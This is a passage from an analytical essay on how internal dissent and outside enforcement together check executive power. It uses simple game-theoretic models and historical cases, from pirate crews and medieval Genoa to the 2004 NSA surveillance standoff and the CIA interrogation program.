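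Legislators must also decide whether to believe the insider. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a disagreement among scholars about this. Some assume that bureaucrats systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating power to them amounts to giving it up. Others assume that oversight is enough to deal with the problem. An official who warns Congress about her superior may be protecting the public or her own budget, and a committee without experts will find it hard to tell which. A leader can therefore easily answer an honest complaint by saying that the official is protecting her budget.

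### The decision rule in both directions

Under the earlier rule, a leader gives way when *G* < *qS* + *L*. Here *q* is the chance that outsiders learn of an override and act, and *L* is what the leader loses internally by overriding. The rule treats the two as separate, but if internal and external checks reinforce each other, *q* depends on whether insiders report the override, and *L* depends on whether outsiders protect those insiders.

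Let *r* be the chance that an insider reports the override, and *a* the chance that outsiders act once they have a report. If outsiders learn of overrides only from insiders, then

*q* = *r* × *a*.

Let *p* measure how well outsiders protect insiders who object, from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full protection). People with better protection report more and resist more, so *r* and *L* both rise with *p*. For illustration, suppose that

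*r* = 0.1 + 0.5*p* and *L* = 1 + 3*p*.

So even without protection, a few people will report and the leader will lose some time and expertise. As in the earlier example, *G* = 10 and *S* = 40. With *a* = 0.5 and full protection, the formulas again give *q* = 0.3 and *L* = 4.

| Situation | *p* | *r* | *a* | *qS* | *L* | *qS* + *L* | Does the check hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides work | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 16 | Yes |
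| Outsiders protect insiders half as well | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 | No |
| Outsiders stop protecting insiders | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| The leader cuts insiders off from Congress and the press | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Outsiders lose interest in reports | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 | No |

When outsiders stop protecting insiders, the outsiders are still just as ready to act on a report and punish the leader. If insiders had kept reporting as before, the leader would have faced an outside penalty of 12 and an internal cost of 1, and this total of 13 would have been enough for the check to hold. The check fails because insiders go quiet, which takes 10 off the outside penalty, while the loss of resistance takes only 3 off the internal cost. With these numbers the check needs *p* to be above about 0.54, so it can fail while insiders still have a good deal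 of protection.

Cutting insiders off from Congress and the press similarly lowers the outside penalty, from 12 to 2, even though no court or committee has become weaker. A leader who cannot defeat Congress can frighten or replace the people who would have informed it. The two Labor Department aides who hunted for the *New York Post*'s source seem to have understood this.

The numbers are invented, and in one respect they probably make the checks look sturdier than they are. In the last row, insiders keep reporting at the same rate even though outsiders mostly ignore them. Real officials would notice that their reports achieved little, and many would stop taking the risk. *r* would then fall too, and outsiders would hear less about later overrides and might miss some they would have cared about.

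The formulas also assume that stronger outside enforcement always helps insiders, which is doubtful. In *Internal Administrative Law*, Metzger and Stack argue that judges enforcing the Administrative Procedure Act weakened the body of rules that agencies write to govern their own staff. When an agency stated a norm that bound its own officials, courts treated it as grounds for outside enforcement. An agency that expects this has a reason to keep its internal rules vague or unwritten, which leaves its staff with less to appeal to when a superior wants to ignore the usual procedure.

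Internal checks can also weaken outside ones. Katyal expects officials who get a fair hearing inside the government to leak less, which he counts as an advantage. It probably is one for honest disagreements about policy. But a leader could also hear dissenters courteously, reject their advice and keep the dispute out of the newspapers. In that case, a good dissent channel lowers *r*. Katyal's design would require reports to Congress, so outsiders would not have to depend on leaks.

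### Goldsmith's many watchers

Jack Goldsmith, who had withdrawn the interrogation memo as head of the Office of Legal Counsel, gave the most optimistic account of internal and external checks working together. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argued that law and politics had heavily constrained the presidency after September 11, contrary to the common view that Bush had escaped all control. Congress and the courts, with a great deal of help, pushed back harder than they usually do in wartime.

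Much of the help came from inside the executive branch, which had hired many more lawyers and had inspectors general reviewing the work of the CIA. The president had to approve covert actions in formal findings, and the executive branch had to tell the intelligence committees in Congress about intelligence activities. Outside the government, reporters and advocacy groups published what they learned and brought lawsuits. Goldsmith called the result a "presidential synopticon", an arrangement in which many people watch one. He thought it worked partly by deterrence, because "officials are much more careful merely by virtue of being watched".

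He pointed to Barack Obama, who had criticized Bush's counterterrorism policies but continued most of them after becoming president in 2009. Katyal, reviewing the book, thought the main reason was that Congress and the courts had already revised those policies. For example, Bush had set up military commissions by his own order, but by the time Obama took office they rested on an act of Congress.

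Katyal did not accept this as a substitute for the older system, because most of the new watchers respond only after a president has acted. He used the Coase theorem from economics to explain the problem. If bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the same efficient arrangement whoever holds the rights at the start. If bargaining is costly, who holds them at the start matters a great deal. A president who must ask Congress first cannot act without its agreement. When he acts first, Congress has to discover what he did, which may take years, and then find the votes to reverse a policy that agencies have already built their work around.

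Presidents can act first and still invite Congress to check them. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, but he called Congress into special session and promised to accept its decision. When Harry Truman seized the nation's steel mills in 1952, he told Congress that it could reject the seizure. Katyal contrasts them with Bush, who did not invite Congress to review his actions in the first years after the September 11 attacks. Without such an invitation, Congress is slow to start a debate, and it can't debate actions that are kept secret from it.

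Katyal also worried that checks that come late can be too strong. The Bush administration told the courts that they had no role in the detainees' cases, and he thought the judges overreacted to that claim. A precedent set this way may bind later presidents for decades.

In *Katyal's Review of Power and Constraint in Harvard Law Review*, a short Lawfare post, Goldsmith (2013) reported that he and Katyal had each accused the other of misunderstanding the American separation of powers. In his full reply, Goldsmith denied that checks divide neatly into those before an act and those after it. A president considering an action looks at existing laws, past court decisions and how Congress reacted last time, so the response to one president's act restrains the next. Goldsmith also said that internal watchers supplement Congress and the courts and spur them on, and were never meant to replace them.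 Without such watchers, he thought, the other two branches would find it harder to hold a president to account.

The decision rule supports Goldsmith on deterrence. The outside penalty always comes after the override and affects the leader's choice only because he expects it. The expected penalty is sometimes smaller, however. A president in his second term cannot run again, a popular one may not suffer much from exposure, and foreigners harmed by a policy cannot vote against it.

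Katyal's argument is stronger where the harm is quick and irreversible. He quotes Dick Cheney, Bush's vice president, as saying that a president could order a nuclear attack and "doesn't have to check with anybody." No later hearing or court judgment could undo such an attack. Only a power to delay or block the order in advance would help, and an inspector general has almost no such power.

Both men expect the internal watchers to falter in an emergency. Goldsmith predicted that after another major attack people would blame the president for failing to prevent it, and then blame the watchers for constraining him. Officials would ask for wider powers, and the watchers would recover their strength only later. Watchers can also lose their posts without an emergency, as many inspectors general did in President Trump's second term.

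Katyal wanted to shorten this cycle with sunset clauses, which end a law or order on a set date unless someone renews it. The PATRIOT Act had one, and many of its new surveillance powers were set to expire after about four years. Under a sunset clause, the president loses the power if Congress does nothing. Katyal cites research which found that American states that review their agencies in this way abolished one in five of the agencies reviewed and changed one in three.

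He suggested limiting all major executive and military orders to three or five years and later justifying each one in a report to Congress. He expected only a modest effect, and conceded that a president might be bolder if he could present a drastic measure as temporary. A sunset clause doesn't need an insider to raise the alarm, but it does need an executive that stops using a power once it expires, and a court or legislature that can respond if the executive continues.

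## The case that checks hold when those inside can refuse to cooperate

A judge can order a president to stop using an expired power, but the court depends on marshals, soldiers and officials to carry out the order, and most of them work for the president. If an inspector general relies on a court to be effective, the court must rely on something else, and so must any further enforcer.

One view is that internal checks ultimately depend on people who have nobody above them to compel them and who refuse together to cooperate. A leader who loses the cooperation of enough of them can't carry out his plans, whatever his formal powers. On this view, courts and newspapers matter largely because they help such people act at the same time.

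### Guards, voters and judges

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed the regress in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If every guard needs another guard, there is soon no one left to appoint. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife.

Hurwicz thought the chain could end in several ways. Some officials, whom he called "intervenors", want to uphold the rules for ethical reasons and have enough power or standing to make others behave. Voters can throw out a supervisor who tolerates corrupt police, even though the police also guard the voters. Three guards can watch one another in a circle, with the first guarding the treasure and watching the third, the second watching the first, and the third watching the second. Ambition can also help. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took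 bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting that also advanced their own careers.

The circle shows that enforcement does not need a top. It fails, though, if the three guards agree to split the treasure.

A division of power is self-enforcing if it lasts because each party does better by upholding it, without a third party to compel them. Economists sometimes call any Nash equilibrium self-enforcing, meaning any situation in which no player can gain by changing only her own move. Hurwicz objected that they usually count only the moves that the rules allow. A player may still gain by bribing or threatening someone, so an analyst has to count illegal moves too.

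Constitutions raise the same difficulty. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that saying courts enforce them "merely pushes the question back" to why powerful people obey judges. Part of his answer is that judges seldom test that obedience. The United States Supreme Court has rarely opposed a strong national majority for long, and most of its major interventions imposed a national consensus on a few states that disagreed. But the Court has also protected flag burning and forbidden school prayer against the wishes of most of the public. Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add friendly justices in the 1930s was unpopular even though he and his program were popular.

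Levinson attributes this to the benefits rivals get from a court they all obey. Parties that expect to lose some elections have a reason to preserve a court that will protect them when they are out of power. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, both sides had an interest in a peaceful settlement under a single president, so the losers could accept a ruling they thought was wrong. Advocacy groups have spent years building legal expertise that would lose much of its value if courts stopped mattering. These motives have limits, since a party that expects to govern forever doesn't need protection for when it is out of power.

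In a reply to Levinson, Josh Chafetz adds that people may uphold a constitution because they feel morally obliged to accept the community's decisions. Like Hurwicz's intervenors, these people do not need a material reward for enforcing a rule.

### Why a ruler might want a check

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In the basic case, the ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If both resist whenever he violates the rights of either, he will lose power, so he respects those rights. But he can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, giving it a reason to stay loyal. The groups also want different things and may disagree about which acts violate their rights.

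Weingast applied this argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings could move against one political party, the Whigs, while the Tories supported the crown. James II then threatened the Tories as well, and leaders of both parties helped to replace him. The settlement that followed listed things a king could not do, which made it easier for both parties to recognize the next violation and react together.

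A ruler may even want his supporters to have this power over him. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) considers a leader seeking power who needs captains to fight for him but can only promise to reward them after he wins. Once he has won, he is tempted to break that promise, and no outside agency can enforce it. Captains who foresee this won't fight for him.

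Myerson compares what happens when different kinds of leaders cheat a captain. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so only that captain withdraws his support. If the captains meet regularly at a court, they learn about the cheating and can all desert. Myerson calls the court weak if they can abandon the leader only when the next challenger arrives, and strong if their loss of confidence brings him down at once.

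In his example, the island's revenue is 90 a year and a challenger appears about once every five years. An absolute leader cannot credibly promise to keep any captains if his rivals have more than about 12 each. A weak court raises that limit to about 16, and a strong court raises it to 38. Competition among leaders with strong courts settles at 30 captains each. Each captain gets 2.5 a year, so the leader pays out 75 of his 90. In peacetime he would prefer to pay only about 23 captains, but fear of the court stops him from dropping the other seven.

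A leader who wants power therefore does better by giving his supporters the means to remove him. Myerson concludes that even an autocrat has a "personal constitution", the standards his supporters expect him to meet. A written constitution can help constrain him if his supporters would see a breach of it as a sign that he might cheat them too.

The result depends on rivals. If challengers came once in 500 years instead of once in five, the weak court's ceiling would fall from about 16 to less than 4 under Myerson's formula. A strong court avoids this problem only because Myerson assumes that a challenger appears as soon as the court loses confidence in the leader. Captains who could not find a replacement for their leader would have much less to threaten him with. Myerson also says that a leader who could freely recruit new supporters would have no incentive to pay the old ones, so the court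 has to control whom he recruits.

### Ten people and an improper order

The same logic applies inside an office. Suppose a leader gives ten staff members an improper order and needs seven of them to carry it out, so four refusals are enough to block it. Anyone who complies gets 0, while anyone who refuses gains 2 if the order is blocked, because she has helped to stop something she thinks is wrong, and loses 6 if it goes ahead, because the leader punishes her.

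Let *b* be the chance that the order is blocked if she refuses. Refusing then pays on average

2*b* − 6(1 − *b*) = 8*b* − 6.

This is positive only if *b* exceeds 0.75. She needs at least three of her nine colleagues to refuse as well. If they decide independently and each has the same chance of refusing, that chance must be above about 39% before she should join them.

The game has two stable outcomes. If everyone expects the others to comply, a lone refuser would lose 6, so everyone complies. If everyone expects the others to refuse, each gains 2 by refusing, so the order fails. The ten people may have the same opinion of the order in both cases.

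Suppose that an outside tribunal can reinstate some of the people whom the leader punishes, which cuts the expected loss from 6 to 2. The expected gain from refusing is then 2*b* − 2(1 − *b*), or 4*b* − 2, and the threshold falls to 0.5. The tribunal can do this by reducing the loss from refusing, without having to confront the leader over the order itself. A lone refuser still expects to lose 2, so refusers still need others to join them.

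The number of staff the leader needs matters even more in this example. If he can manage with four, seven people have to refuse.

| Situation | Refusals needed to block | Loss if the order goes ahead | Threshold for *b* | How likely each colleague must be to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader needs seven, no tribunal | 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 39% |
| Leader needs seven, tribunal | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 29% |
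| Leader needs four, no tribunal | 7 | 6 | 0.75 | 71% |
| Leader needs four, tribunal | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 61% |

Staff have to trust one another much more when the tribunal exists but the leader needs only four people than when there is no tribunal and he needs seven.

Conscience can also start a refusal. If someone would feel as bad about complying as about losing 3, she refuses whenever 8*b* − 6 is more than −3, so her threshold is only 0.375. If complying would feel worse than losing 6, she refuses even when she expects to be alone. If three of the ten people are like this and the other seven know it, the choice changes for the seven, because any one of the seven who joins the three is certain to block the order.

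The game also shows why *L*, the internal loss from an override, can be hard to predict. Three refusals do the leader little harm, but a fourth makes him lose the whole project. He may therefore override a check for years while losing almost nothing, and then find that he can't.

### Slow work and later trials

Officials can also obey slowly. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013), Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn model a ruler who picks a policy and officials who then decide how hard to work on it. If the policy is illegal, the officials may be punished once the ruler has fallen, and he is more likely to fall if they work less. An official whose colleagues are working hard expects the ruler to survive, so she has little to fear from working hard too. If her colleagues slow down, she has more reason to slow down as well, because the ruler looks weaker.

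In their numerical example, officials put in 2 units of effort for a legal order. For an illegal one, they put in either about 1.88 or about 0.59, depending on what they expect of each other. The ruler values a unit of effort as much as a unit of policy, so he would move his policy up to 0.12 units from his ideal to stay within the law if an illegal order would get the higher effort, and up to 1.41 units if it would get the lower. The difference of about 1.28 units, which is most of the restraint in the second case, comes from the officials' expectations about each other.

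The larger effect depends on the source of the remaining 0.12, which is the prospect of later sanctions. Dragu and Polborn find that without any such prospect, the officials in their model would put full effort into illegal orders, because nothing would distinguish those from legal ones. Courts that are powerless today can still restrain a ruler if officials think the courts may recover. Dragu and Polborn cite Greece, where a new government prosecuted soldiers and police within two years of the return to democracy in 1974, and Chile and Argentina, where hundreds of convictions began more than twenty years after military rule ended.

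The ten-person game gives a similar result. If people expect a later penalty for complying, worth 2 on average, they will refuse once *b* exceeds 0.5, just as they would with the tribunal. The penalty disappears if they expect the leader to hold power forever.

### When refusal works

Joint refusal restrains a leader only if he needs the people who refuse. The State Department's lawyers could only argue with President Bush about the Geneva Conventions, because he could issue his decision without them. He had more to fear from the senior Justice Department officials who threatened to resign together in 2004. Dragu and Polborn point to the Arab uprisings of 2011. Soldiers in Tunisia and Egypt did not use force against the protesters, and the rulers fell. In Bahrain and Syria, soldiers were willing to shoot, and the rulers held on. A leader may also reduce his need for such people by training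 substitutes, hiring contractors or replacing staff with AI, so those who could have blocked him last year may no longer be able to.

People who might refuse also have to know what the others intend. Cason and Mui (2015) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which a leader could take money from one subordinate and share it with another. Resistance succeeded only if both subordinates took part. They resisted together 15% of the time when communication was restricted and 58% of the time when they could write freely to each other. In a later experiment with repeated rounds, in which small groups made every decision, Cason and Mui again found that communication helped to deter leaders. Laboratory subjects risk a few dollars, so we can infer little from these rates about people who risk prison. The effect of communication probably carries over better, because frightened people have even more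 need to know whether others will join them.

A leader can prevent this by making staff afraid to confide in each other. Myerson treats Stalin as an exception to his theory because Stalin sowed so much suspicion that his courtiers could not coordinate against him, even though many of them were in danger. Myerson thinks nobody would have supported such a leader early on if they had foreseen how he would rule, so he calls these tyrannies failures of expectation. This explains why such tyrannies should rarely arise, but it does not give people a way out once the leader has control.

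Refusers also have to agree on what counts as a breach. Ten people may all dislike an order while only two think it is bad enough to refuse. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can punish wrongdoing without a central enforcer if they share a standard for what deserves punishment. They think an institution can provide that standard if its rules are clear, stable, open and general. A court can do this even if it has no police. So can an ethics office or a widely known rule against torture, as long as everyone knows that everyone else knows the standard.

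This gives outside bodies a different role from the one they had in the rule with *q* and *S*. Apart from any penalty, a court's judgment may be useful as a signal that other people will also refuse. Leaders also have a reason to keep rules vague or get a lawyer's opinion that an order is legal. Even if the opinion convinces no one, it can make each member of staff doubt that her colleagues will refuse.

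### Pirate captains

Pirates had to give their captain enough power to fight battles, but they could not sue him if he cheated them. Many knew how captains could abuse power. The New Yorker's *The Pirates Code* describes naval and merchant captains who beat sailors at will, treated dissent as mutiny and kept full rations for themselves while their men went hungry.

The economist Peter Leeson studied how pirates solved this in his 2007 article *An-arrgh-chy*. Crews elected both a captain, who had complete authority in battle, and a quartermaster, who at other times handed out the food, punished offenders and divided the plunder. Leeson found that pirates kept an "unrestricted right to depose any captain for any reason", as quoted in a review by C4SS, a libertarian think tank. These rules were in written articles that differed somewhat from crew to crew.

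The threat of losing his post restrained a pirate captain, and his crew had the numbers to remove him. According to *governance without government* (2008), a blog post on Leeson's article, the average crew on 37 pirate ships between 1716 and 1726 had about 80 men. They lived close together, so they could find out what the others thought, and they knew from the ship's articles what the captain was not allowed to do. He also needed them to sail the ship. When Charles Vane declined to attack a French warship in 1718, his crew voted him out the next day and replaced him with the quartermaster, Jack Rackham.

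Merchant captains needed their crews about as much as pirate captains did, but shipowners and courts also backed them. A merchant sailor who defied his captain could be hanged for mutiny. A pirate risked less by voting against his captain, who could not call on a court. Outside enforcement can therefore protect a leader from his subordinates as well as protecting them from him, so losing it does not always make the leader stronger.

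The check served only the pirates who operated it and did nothing for the people they robbed. Pirates wanted a captain who would share the plunder fairly, and some also wanted one without mercy. Another crew removed Edward England after he spared the captain of a ship it had captured.

This check could also fail the crew. In June 1718 Edward Teach, known as Blackbeard, ran his largest ship aground off North Carolina, then sailed away with the plunder and a few dozen chosen men, leaving the rest behind. Members of his company believed he had grounded the ship on purpose. By the time the crew learned that he had found a way to do without most of them, it was too late to vote.

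### Genoa's hired magistrate

Medieval Genoa had a harder problem, because its rival clans had private armies and each could hope to take the whole city. Around 1099, leading families set up the commune, a shared city government under elected consuls. No higher authority could make them keep to it. *On the Political Foundations of the Late Medieval Commercial Revolution* (1994), by the economic historian Avner Greif, analyzes Genoa's political institutions as self-enforcing agreements.

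For half a century the clans mostly kept the peace by deterring each other, but this limited their trade. Cooperating overseas would have made the city richer, and so more tempting for one clan to seize. Greif (1997), in *Self-enforcing Political System and Economic Growth*, argues that the clans could cooperate only to the extent that none would gain by breaking their agreement. They could safely cooperate more when the emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened northern Italy in the 1150s, because a clan that started a civil war would have exposed itself to him. After he turned his attention elsewhere, the clans fought each other.

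In 1194, with the factions at war again, the Genoese hired a podestà, a nobleman from another city, to govern for a year. He brought his own judges and soldiers. His force was too small to hold Genoa against the united clans, but if one clan attacked another, he and the victim could probably defeat the attacker together.

The podestà used this threat to restrain the clans, which restrained him in turn through his pay, his short term and his lack of local allies. Italian cities usually examined a podestà's conduct before they let him go home. In Greif's account, he also had little to gain by helping one clan win, because once that clan controlled the city it would have no reason to reward him. Myerson's captains have the same problem with their leader's promises, but here it protected the city because nobody could credibly promise the podestà a bribe.

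The podestà resembled an outside enforcer, but the people he policed chose and paid him. He was effective only while the clans were divided enough to need him and evenly matched enough for his few soldiers to matter. He also left the clans armed. In 1257 commoners, who had little share in the arrangement, rose up and made Guglielmo Boccanegra captain of the people, in charge of the city. In 1270 two of the great families, the Doria and the Spinola, took power together, which a system designed to stop one clan from dominating another could not prevent. They still employed a podestà but governed the city themselves.

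Venice, where a closed class of patricians ruled, did better than its rival Genoa. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) credits the Venetian constitution with restraining the city's elite through dispersed power, complicated elections, term limits and oaths of office. These made it harder for a few families to plan a takeover, because nobody could be sure who would hold which office next.

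### Discipline inspectors in China

The Chinese Communist Party has a large internal watchdog, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection. The commission and its local branches investigate party members for corruption and disloyalty. They can detain suspects for months without a lawyer, recommend their expulsion from the party and pass their cases to prosecutors. The party controls the courts and newspapers, so neither supervises the commission or its branches independently.

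Officials below the top have good reason to fear the party's inspectors. In 2014 the party expelled Zhou Yongkang, who had run the country's police and courts and had sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, its highest body. A court sentenced him to life in prison the next year. The inspectors could pursue him because he had retired and Xi Jinping, the party leader, wanted the case to proceed.

The commission works under the leadership of the party's Central Committee, which Xi heads as general secretary. Local inspectors long had the same problem on a smaller scale, because they depended on the local party secretaries they were meant to watch. From 2013 the party gave higher-level commissions more say over local appointments and cases, so a province can now protect an inspector who investigates a corrupt city secretary. But inspectors at each level rely on the level above to protect them,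 and there is no level above the top leadership to protect those who investigate it.

In 1969, during Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, the Chinese Communist Party adopted a new constitution that left out its earlier control commissions. The party did not restore a central discipline body until 1978, two years after Mao's death. In the following decade, Hu Yaobang fell in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989 after Deng Xiaoping and other party elders turned against them, and the discipline body removed neither leader. The elders had their own followers in the party and the army, so a general secretary could not govern without the elders' support.

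This fits Meng's argument in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain autocrats only when they give other elites access to the state. This strengthens potential challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over power and resources. A discipline commission that answers to the leader gives his colleagues no such access. China's commission was in no position to object when the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, by 2,958 votes to 2.

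The inspectors also make it harder for others to refuse. An official who considers resisting an improper order has to sound out colleagues, and any of them might report the conversation. In the ten-person game, each member of staff is then less sure that three others will join her, so the order can go ahead even if all ten object.

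## Secret surveillance and interrogation programs after 2001

After September 11, President Bush started two secret programs, one to intercept communications without a court's permission and the other to question captured terrorism suspects using harsh methods. For several years, almost no judge, legislator or reporter knew of them, and nearly everyone in a position to object worked for the president. Courts, Congress and newspapers still existed, however, so neither program shows what insiders can do when there is no outside enforcer at all.

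### A signature every 45 days

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a secret court before it conducts electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to conduct surveillance without such orders in a program code-named Stellar Wind. The NSA intercepted international calls and emails when it believed that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a linked group. It also collected metadata (records of who had contacted whom) in bulk.

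Much of what the public knows about the program comes from the Offices of the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which the inspectors general of five agencies wrote because Congress ordered a review. The president renewed his authorization about every 45 days, and each time the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, certified that it was lawful. No law required Ashcroft's signature, but Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told the investigators that it reassured the NSA and the private companies helping it. He also thought it would have political value if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the program, so the White House sought internal approval partly because it might later face outside review.

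President Bush personally decided which lawyers could know about the NSA's surveillance program. Until mid-2003, the only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI who knew were Attorney General John Ashcroft, John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), and James Baker, who represented the government before the surveillance court. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know that Yoo was writing opinions on the program. The NSA's lawyers could not read those opinions, and David Addington, the vice president's counsel, would not let the NSA's inspector general see them either. Ashcroft relied on Yoo when he certified the program some 20 times, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009).

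Yoo made mistakes that a second lawyer might have caught. FISA allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. Yoo argued that FISA did not restrict the president's wartime powers, but he never mentioned the 15-day rule. He also misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. When he left in May 2003, his replacement, Patrick Philbin, noticed the problems and persuaded Addington to give Jack Goldsmith, the new head of OLC, access to the program. Secrecy had kept the program from facing legal objections for about two years, until the staff changed.

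### March 2004

Goldsmith and Philbin warned the White House in December 2003 that the program might not be able to continue in its current form. By early March 2004, they and Deputy Attorney General James Comey had concluded that parts of it had no legal support. Attorney General John Ashcroft agreed with them on March 4. Later that day he went into the hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey assumed his powers. The program's authorization was due to expire on March 11.

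On March 9, Comey told Vice President Cheney and others that he could not support renewing the program without changes. Cheney warned that Comey was risking thousands of lives. The next afternoon the White House briefed eight congressional leaders and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales said afterward that the leaders had agreed the program should continue, but three of the Democrats present later disputed this.

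That evening, Bush sent his chief of staff, Andrew Card, and Gonzales to the intensive care unit to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft told Card and Gonzales that he shared the legal concerns and that, in any case, Comey was now the Attorney General. Comey later testified to the Senate that he thought he had witnessed "an effort to take advantage of a very sick man" (KPBS, 2007).

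Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's signature in place of Ashcroft's. In the new authorization, he asserted that his powers as commander in chief displaced FISA. The override worked at first. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, agreed to continue the program. He told DOJ OIG that he had relied on the congressional leaders' support, the Justice Department's past approvals and his own lawyers' advice. Even Comey decided on March 12 not to stop the FBI from cooperating, because Goldsmith had advised him that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch.

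The objectors had no formal powers left, but they could still resign. Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation, and Comey believed that at least half a dozen other senior officials were ready to resign too. Ashcroft's chief of staff asked them to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with them. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, FBI Director Robert Mueller wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the FBI from the program and would resign if Bush ordered it back in without further legal advice from the Attorney General.

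Bush met privately with Comey and then with Mueller that morning. By Comey's account, the president complained that he was hearing about the problem at the last minute and asked for time until May 6. Comey refused and told him that Mueller was about to resign. Bush then told Mueller to work out the legal problems with Comey and the intelligence agencies.

On March 16 Comey advised in writing that some activities had to stop at once. Gonzales phoned Mueller to ask whether he would resign if the president went ahead anyway, and Mueller said he would have to consider it seriously. That evening Gonzales sent Comey a letter saying that the president had already settled the legal question. The next day, Bush decided to make the changes.

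### What stopped and what continued

In 2009 the inspectors general could not say publicly which activities had caused the dispute. A leaked NSA document later pointed to the bulk collection of Internet metadata, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NSA report says internet ‘metadata’ logs were focus of visit to Ashcroft*. Bush withdrew the authority for it on March 19, 2004, and the NSA stopped a week later. According to a passage from the same document in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013), the Justice Department and the NSA immediately began recreating the authority in another form. EFF, a digital rights group, dates the surveillance court's first order allowing the collection to July 14, 2004.

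| Activity | After March 2004 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk Internet metadata | Stopped on March 26, resumed in July under a court order | The NSA ended it in 2011 |
| Bulk phone metadata | Continued on the president's authority | Court orders from May 2006; Congress ended it in 2015 |
| Content of international calls and emails | Continued on the president's authority, with narrower targets | Court orders from early 2007; new laws in 2007 and 2008 |

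Ashcroft signed the next authorization in May. A day later, Goldsmith finished a 108-page opinion that relied mainly on Congress's 2001 authorization of military force. It kept, as a fallback, the argument that FISA could not constitutionally restrict the president. The opinion was much more careful than Yoo's work, but it still allowed surveillance without a warrant.

Salon's *George W. Bush's false heroes* (2014), a hostile account, criticizes the objectors, who persuaded a judge to approve the collection that they would not approve themselves. They told her that the statute gave her no choice if the application met its terms. People whose records the NSA collected gained little from the change, but a court order was a better check on the president than an internal opinion, because the judge could attach conditions and learn of violations. Addington thought the difference mattered. Baker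 recalled him saying that they were "one bomb away from getting rid of this obnoxious Court".

### The interrogation program

In 2002 the CIA began questioning terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. Torture is a federal crime, so the agency wanted the Justice Department's assurance that its methods were not torture. On August 1, 2002, Bybee signed two OLC opinions. One, largely Yoo's work, held that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as that of a serious injury such as organ failure. It also argued that the ban might not bind interrogators acting on the president's wartime orders. The other approved ten methods for interrogating a captive named Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

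These opinions went through more review than the ones on surveillance. DOJ OIG notes that at least one other OLC lawyer helped Yoo draft them, Philbin reviewed the drafts and Bybee approved them. OLC still had to withdraw the opinions later, so adding a few reviewers from the same small office, who advised the same client, was evidently not enough.

The lawyers most likely to object were the State Department's legal staff, who had fought Yoo over the Geneva Conventions, but they did not see the drafts. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the White House had also kept Secretary of State Colin Powell from learning the details of the CIA's methods until September 2003. Katyal had complained of exclusions like these.

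Lawyers within the military briefly had more success in a separate dispute. In December 2002, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld approved harsh interrogation methods for the military prison at Guantánamo Bay. Alberto Mora, the Navy's top civilian lawyer, heard about the abuse from Navy investigators. On January 15, 2003, he gave the Defense Department's general counsel a draft memo describing the methods as unlawful and said he would sign it that day, which would have put his objection on record. Rumsfeld responded within hours by suspending his approval and setting up a working group. Several senior military lawyers in the group objected in writing, but the department told them to follow a new opinion by Yoo. It completed the final report in April without showing it to Mora or the military lawyers, who did not learn of it for about a year.

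The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, began a review in January 2003 after a senior official reported that interrogators had used unapproved methods. Other employees had told him they were worried about human rights violations. In his report of May 7, 2004, Helgerson wrote that an interrogator had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. He also found that officers had waterboarded prisoners more often, and with more water, than the Justice Department had anticipated in its legal opinion. They had waterboarded one man 183 times. The opinion also did not address the treaty ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. Helgerson could recommend changes to the program but had no power to stop it.

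On April 28, 2004, CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and in June the *Washington Post* published Bybee's opinion on the meaning of torture. Goldsmith, who already thought the opinion unsound, withdrew it that month and resigned. He told the Justice Department's inspector general that he was exhausted, had an offer from Harvard, and doubted he could still lead his office effectively after withdrawing several of its opinions. The CIA's director suspended the harsh interrogation methods.

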